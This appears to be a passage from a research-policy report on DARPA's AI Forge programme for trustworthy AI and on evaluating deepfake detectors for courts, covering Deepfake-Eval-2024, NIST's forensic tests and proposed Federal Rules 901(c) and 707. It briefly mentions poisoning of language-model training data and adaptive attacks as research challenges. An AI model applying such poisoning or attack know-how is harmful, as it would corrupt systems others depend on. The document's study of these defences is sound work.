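| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2: keep working against adaptive attackers; keep AI secure and available through an attack |
| Assurance | None | 2: verify scientific results beyond human expertise; justify trust in a system over time |
| **Total** | **15** | **9** |

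Some of this is rearrangement. The challenge on checking scientific results used to come under interpretability, where it never fitted well, and the two remaining interpretability challenges seem to absorb most of the other four. Robustness changed more, losing the separate challenges that the first cycle had for poisoned training data, groups of cooperating agents, systems that keep learning during use, and benchmarks. A team could probably still propose work on poisoning as a form of compromise, but the emphasis has moved from building models that resist an attack to keeping a mission going after one succeeds.

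Frequent revision suits a field where problems can become obsolete within months, but it is awkward for researchers. A project lasts 12 months, so by the time a first-cycle team demonstrates its results, DARPA will have revised the list about twice, and the council may have lost interest in the question. A rejected team can apply again only if its idea still matches something on the new list.

By August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* describes the first cycle as closed, and the schedule for the next was due on 23 October. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals has named a winner on the programme's public pages, so readers cannot yet compare the council's choices with the challenges' requirements.

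### How small is AI Forge?

DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If it makes eight, each at the first cycle's cap, the programme would cost $12 million a year excluding computing, slightly more than the $10 million DARPA requested for GARD in fiscal 2024. The 129 institutions may each submit one abstract in each of two cycles, so eight awards would go to about 3 per cent of the possible abstracts.

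AI Forge's funding is generous for an individual team. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered its larger projects the same $1.5 million, but over four years. A team whose university charges overheads of 55 per cent on direct costs would have about $970,000 to spend, enough for part of a professor's salary, four postdoctoral researchers and several students. But recruiting a good postdoctoral researcher can take half a year, and few people will move across the country for a job that lasts only another six months. AI Forge therefore favours large groups that can move existing staff to a new problem, which undoes some of the equality that the one-abstract rule was meant to create.

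The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, is starting dozens of projects for every one in AI Forge that studies whether AI can be trusted, though this is a crude comparison because projects differ in size. The department chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). It added the last 18 in October, bringing the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). AI Forge's new challenge on verifying scientific results deals with a problem that many of these projects may run into.

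Some critics think short grants are the wrong tool altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, size and technical depth for this work, and credits CAISI only with a base of expertise. It proposes a permanent laboratory, which an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract. The laboratory could keep a team on one problem for a decade and maintain its tools afterwards. However, it would take years to build and would have to compete with AI companies for staff while paying government salaries or not much more. AI Forge excludes existing laboratories of this type, so for now the programme cannot draw on their staff or their capacity for long-term work.

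### Would companies have done it anyway?

The case for AI Forge depends on DARPA's claim that companies neglect these 15 problems because solving them brings no quick profit. That is hard to believe of all 15, since adaptive attacks threaten the companies' own products. The largest AI companies also have interpretability teams that can examine the internal states of their newest models, which university teams usually cannot do. In AI Forge's first cycle, researchers were to use commercial models through cloud services, which normally return a model's answers but not its internal states. Unless the companies grant special access, university researchers will have to develop their causal methods on models with public weights and hope the methods also work on commercial ones.

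Companies sometimes publish this kind of research too. The finding about 250 poisoned documents came from a team that included people from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The example is awkward for both sides because Anthropic took part without needing AI Forge, but it worked with two publicly funded institutes, and the result might have been less complete or less widely believed without them.

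Public money adds something only if no company would soon have done the work and released it in a form that others could use. Suppose the council funds ten projects at $1.5 million each, and companies would have published equivalents of six of them within a year. The government has then paid $15 million for four new results, or $3.75 million each, which may still be a fair price. If the companies would have kept those six secret, all ten projects add something, because a military tester or a smaller company can now use the results. The open-source rule is therefore a stronger justification for AI Forge than the claim that companies neglect this work.

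The challenges on tracing failures from outside, proving limits on the effect of poisoned data and building credible benchmarks all serve buyers more than sellers, so companies have little reason to give this work away. The challenges on causal interpretability of the largest models and defences for commercial agents are much closer to what companies do for themselves. The council could account for this difference by asking each applicant what companies already do on the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly asks whether the research would happen without its grant.

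The companies' role in the programme makes the question harder. Eight of them helped choose the challenges, and DARPA plans a forum in which companies, universities and agencies identify, fund and manage the research together. DARPA tells the companies that they can "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" and help shape how future systems are checked. The companies know better than anyone which problems their staff are not working on. They also have an interest in having taxpayers pay for the dull or expensive ones, and in excluding questions whose answers might embarrass them. DARPA could resolve much of the doubt by publishing who sits on the governing council and how members vote when their company stands to gain.

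The security agencies' leadership also limits what the programme covers, though less than one might expect. The methods for tracing an agent's mistake would work as well in a hospital as in a supply depot, and the hospital will be free to use them. The programme does not cover research on people, such as whether an explanation helps a nurse make a better decision, or synthetic-media forensics. None of the 15 challenges concerned forged images, sound or video, and neither do the nine that replaced them, so AI Forge does not replace the NSF grants on deepfakes that researchers lost in 2025.

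AI Forge's most serious weakness is probably in testing. Its published procedure has no separate test team like those of MediFor, GARD and TrojAI. Each project ends with a demonstration that the researchers prepare themselves and present to the council that approved the idea a year earlier. The other winners may all have worked on different problems. CAISI already evaluates models and belongs to the partnership, so it could run a common test at the end of each cycle if Congress gave it the staff. The procedure also includes no plan for who will maintain a tool that works after the demonstration.

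## Testing deepfake detectors for police and courts, 2024 to 2026

AI Forge does not cover forged media, but the AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic work. Police laboratories and courts have few trustworthy ways to compare detectors. Most published scores come from test files chosen by the detectors' developers, and these scores have poorly predicted how well detectors work on deepfakes found online.

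### Real deepfakes from 2024

The clearest evidence comes from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked suspicious files for journalists and later for the public. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from files that the service's users submitted and posts that people flagged on social media in 2024. The test contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Because someone had doubts about each file, the collection is probably harder for detectors than a random sample of the internet. It is also closer to the work of a police laboratory, which tends to receive disputed files.

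Seven people labelled the files. They searched for the original picture or recording, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as a mouth out of sync with the voice. They dropped any file they could not label. The researchers then ran nine free detectors on the new collection and compared their scores with those on the test sets from the detectors' original papers.

| Free detectors, three of each kind | AUC on earlier test sets | AUC on the 2024 files | Average fall reported |
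|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 50% |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 48% |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 45% |

The individual video scores imply an average fall of about 41 per cent, not 50, but even the higher figure understates the failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a perfect detector that lost half its AUC would do no better than guessing. The video detectors lost about 89 per cent of their average advantage over guessing, the image detectors 92 per cent and the audio detectors 97 per cent.

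Old training data explains much of this. When the researchers retrained the detectors on 60 per cent of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best AUC rose to 0.82 for video and 0.92 for audio. The best image detector reached only 0.73, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from. This test favoured the detectors because the training and test files came from the same year and the same sources, whereas a laboratory must also detect fakes made after its detector was trained.

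The retrained audio detectors were still about 18 per cent less accurate on clips with background music, which any forger can add. Before retraining, video detectors were 17 per cent less accurate on videos in which the forger had changed an object, a place or a body, but not a face, than on other videos. After retraining, they were 35 per cent less accurate. Most detectors look for altered faces, but a trial may depend on whether an object, such as a knife, was present.

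### Commercial tools and human analysts

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, as sold in December 2024. The best video model was right 78 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.79. The best image model reached 82 per cent and 0.90, and the best audio model 89 per cent and 0.93. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team labelled some uncertain recordings as fake only when at least two commercial detectors agreed.

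About 99 per cent of the pictures the image model flagged were fake, but it missed 29 per cent of the fakes. That balance might suit a prosecutor who needs to be sure before charging someone with forgery, but a newspaper that wants to keep fakes off its front page would probably prefer a model that misses fewer of them, even if it wrongly flags more real pictures.

The seven companies included Hive, which won the Pentagon's deepfake contract that same month, and Reality Defender. Their contracts with TrueMedia.org required the researchers to hide which company earned which score, so a police force choosing between the two products can see the best score but not which product earned it.

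The researchers estimated, without testing it, that human analysts would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, more often than any of the commercial models. They based this on a second review of a tenth of the files, in which the reviewers disagreed on between 6.6 and 9 per cent, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The analysts could also search the web for the original and set aside files they found too hard, while the detectors had only the file. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well people spot fakes by eye, but it does support looking for the original first.

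### Photographs like those in court

The CIFAR-supported team of computer scientists and legal scholars in Canada has since built a test around the kinds of photographs that lawyers submit. In *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, prepared for a conference in November 2026, McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe 1,505 surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs, of which 720 are authentic and 785 are fake.

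The team made the fakes with recent tools from OpenAI, Google and Adobe, using short prompts that anybody could type. In 349 pictures the software changed the conditions, for example by adding snow to a road. In another 301 it changed one important detail, such as the colour of a traffic light, the dent in a car or the presence of a person. It generated the remaining 135 from scratch. The pictures with one important detail changed are the most worrying for a court, because nearly everything in them is genuine and the false detail may decide the case.

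The researchers ran four free detectors on the collection without retraining them. The best had an AUC of 0.674. At its normal setting, it caught 47 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the authentic pictures. Another had a similar AUC, 0.639, but caught only 0.3 per cent of the fakes because its threshold was far too high for these images. An office that installed it without adjusting the threshold would get almost no alerts and might conclude that its evidence was authentic.

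The best detector did much better on consumer photographs (0.78) than on dashcam stills (0.55). It also gave very low scores to some fakes refined by hand in Photoshop. The experiment did not include commercial tools, which did better than free ones on the 2024 files, so it cannot show how the best products would perform on this material.

Whether a false alarm or a missed forgery does more damage in court depends on whose picture it is and what it proves, although McConvey and colleagues argue that wrongly casting doubt on a genuine picture is worse. An innocent defendant may lose an alibi if a detector wrongly flags their dashcam still, or may go to prison if it misses a forged surveillance frame from the other side. A court needs to know how often a detector makes each error, which an AUC does not show.

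### What an alarm is worth

Even a much better detector can raise mostly false alarms when few of the files it checks are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real files. If a police unit runs it on 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake, it flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real files. Only about 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are correct.

In general, if *s* is the share of fakes a detector catches, *f* the share of real files it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of files that are fake:

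share of alarms that are right = *s* · *p* ÷ [*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)]

The table applies the formula to this detector and to the best free one on the court photographs.

| Share of files that are fake | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | Catches 47%, wrongly flags 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% of alarms right | 2% of alarms right |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 68% |

The same alarm can therefore justify very different conclusions, depending on the other evidence. It is a reason to look again at a random photograph from a seized phone, but it strengthens an existing doubt if a witness has already contradicted the photograph. An expert who tells a jury that a tool is "95 per cent accurate" has left out the number the jury most needs, which is how likely the photograph was to be fake before it was tested. Often nobody knows that number.

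A clean result can also mislead. If a judge thinks a disputed picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and the weaker detector does not flag it, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50 to 41 per cent. With the stronger detector, it would fall to 5 per cent.

### NIST's forensic evaluation

NIST's open media forensics tests had ranked detectors, partly on fakes from 2018. Its newer programme, which NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes, aims to help forensic examiners find out whether a particular tool is good enough for a particular kind of case. Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024), in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, set out its seven steps:

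1. Bring in the researchers, companies and policymakers who have a stake in the result.
2. Define what the evaluation covers, including the systems and the measures.
3. Build the framework of methods, data and tools, with attention to how people use a detector as well as to its scores.
4. Work with outside specialists in data collection, deepfake generation and detection.
5. Run the evaluation with participants and collect their feedback.
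6. Report strengths and weaknesses along with the scores.
7. Update the tasks and data, then repeat.

The most important design choice is to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones. For example, a detector might be trained on StyleGAN images and then tested on images from Stable Diffusion, which works quite differently. The gap between its scores on older and newer fakes estimates how much a laboratory's detection score will drop when the next generator appears. MediFor's yearly tests could not separate this effect from the effect of harder test images.

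NIST tested two image detectors on fakes from generators they had not seen. One struggled, while the other still worked well. Two detectors are too few to show how common the problem is, but an ordinary test on familiar fakes could have missed the difference between them. University groups at Buffalo and Drexel and the company Deep Media AI helped with the detectors and the data.

In its pilot, NIST also degraded test files with blur, several kinds of visual noise, and image and video compression. Its planned guidelines call for low-quality surveillance footage and files compressed by social media sites. A shop's security camera may record too little detail to preserve the traces a detector relies on, and an examiner should know this before reporting that the software "found no manipulation".

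Under the guidelines, laboratories would also retest a tool after each software update. When a company retrains a detector to catch fakes from a new generator, the new version may miss older fakes that the previous one caught. If a detector flagged a recording in January and the company updated the detector three times before a November trial, the defence would need the January version and its test results to check the finding.

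### The Challenge Kit and Deepfakes 2026

NIST's Deepfake Challenge Kit is meant to teach examiners to run such tests themselves. It contains sample genuine and manipulated files, software that calculates the ROC curve and AUC, and a technical document that covers the process from choosing the question to writing a report for a judge. A laboratory would use the sample files as a model for its own test set; for example, a unit that handles mostly doorbell-camera video would collect doorbell footage.

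Local testing makes sense after the dashcam result, since a tool with a good national average could still fail on the files a particular laboratory receives. But to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an examiner needs to test about 300 genuine clips without a false alarm, and about 300 more for each other kind of camera. Small police laboratories would do better to pool their files.

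NIST's *GenAI* page describes a second NIST project, Deepfakes 2026, meant to give researchers a harder benchmark. NIST starts with realistic faces that belong to no real person, then swaps faces and bodies or changes the setting. It also alters the images to mislead detectors while keeping them convincing to people. It uses face-recognition software to check that the results resemble real impersonation.

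Invented faces let NIST create fakes without putting a real person's face into a compromising picture, and they make the data easier to share. But the "original" in each pair is also machine-made, so a detector that flags both pictures may be correctly detecting that they were generated without detecting the swap. To measure false alarms, a test also needs camera photographs of real people.

Little of this was ready for use in court in 2026. The guidelines were still only planned when NIST last updated its page on the forensic programme on 17 August, 13 months after the Action Plan. The agency had not yet published a request for information asking examiners which tools they use and what evidence they handle. Its public pages on the two projects describe the methods but give no scores for named detectors.

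### How courts decide what is real

American courts can admit a video without using a deepfake detector. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant argued that AI could have produced the video, but offered no evidence that it had. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction and the decision to admit the video.

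Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets a similarly low bar. The party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, and a knowledgeable witness is usually sufficient. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) points out that the federal rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. That assumption mattered less in Iowa, where the witness knew details that a stranger making a fake would have found hard to get right, than it does when the only witness honestly says that the voice on a recording sounds like the defendant's.

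The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules has considered two additions, one of which, draft Rule 901(c), deals with suspected deepfakes. The party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that someone had fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely genuine than not. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, under the draft's explanatory note, a witness's word would not ordinarily meet this higher standard, since a good fake can fool someone who was there.

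The draft would cover only AI fabrication. A party who suspects a fake often cannot know whether the forger used an AI generator or ordinary editing software, and the harm to the case is the same either way.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. Rule 702 already requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explained in its May report that a party might avoid that requirement by presenting the output through someone who merely "pressed the button". Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards when no expert testifies. It would probably also cover a deepfake detector's score, since that is also AI output.

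### Where the rules stand

The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The law firm Baker Botts counted more than 70 written responses. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was sufficient and the proposal addressed speculative future needs.

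On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Its new draft replaces "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commenters had found too broad, with "artificial intelligence". The draft would also require a party to notify the other side and, in ordinary cases, to have an expert explain how the system produced its result.

The committee had kept Rule 901(c) in reserve since 2025 so it could act quickly if deepfakes became a problem, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains. There is still little evidence of a problem. In a January 2026 survey, only 15 of 931 federal judges said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording before them as a deepfake.

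That number includes only suspicions that someone voiced, so it misses fakes that fooled everyone. Brinsa recounts a Texas case that one judge mentioned in the survey. An informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, but the government later dropped the charges, and the court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has shown that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

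The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and heard from a panel that included James Horan, who worked on NIST's forensic evaluation. Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can no longer distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on provenance records or watermarks, so they know the technology well but have a professional stake in the alternative to detection. Anderson may be right about a universal detector, but the forecast is less convincing for narrower tools, given how much retraining improved the results for audio.

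Neither rule was in force by December 2026, and judges still relied on Rules 901 and 702. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. The committee above the drafting committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

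### Is a voluntary benchmark enough for a judge?

Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted courts to always require an expert before admitting AI output. Others thought unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. The revised draft is closer to the first view but lets a judge accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. If NIST's benchmark produces results for named products, those results could become the obvious choice for such proof.

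One argument for relying on a benchmark is that a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer may not be able to afford a specialist to examine the prosecution's detector. Published error rates would let that lawyer cross-examine the police examiner about the detector's accuracy at no cost. A judge could also consider the rates at a hearing without the jury, even if they would be inadmissible at trial, because most evidence rules do not apply there.

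A benchmark score would not be enough under the draft, though, because the party would have to show both that the method is reliable and that someone applied it reliably to the facts of the case. A good average score helps with the first requirement. For the second, someone has to explain whether the disputed file resembles the files in the test. The detector might be acceptable for a consumer photograph, where its AUC was 0.78, but close to useless for a dashcam still, where its AUC was 0.55.

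Another weakness is that the test is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay out. Large police forces could give companies a strong reason to take part, without a new law, by buying only detectors with published results for the current version. A laboratory could instead test a detector itself with the Challenge Kit, but this is a weaker substitute because the laboratory would be grading a tool it has already bought and whose results it wants a court to accept.

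Error rates would matter more if the committee adopted Rule 901(c). A defendant facing a genuine but damaging video could run it through one detector after another until one flagged it as fake. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of real files and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a judge accepted that single alarm as enough to support a finding of fabrication, the prosecution in a case like the one in Iowa would have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely genuine than not, and the victim's testimony might no longer be enough. A judge who knew the detector's false-alarm rate and asked how many others the defendant had tried could recognise that the alarm was weak evidence.
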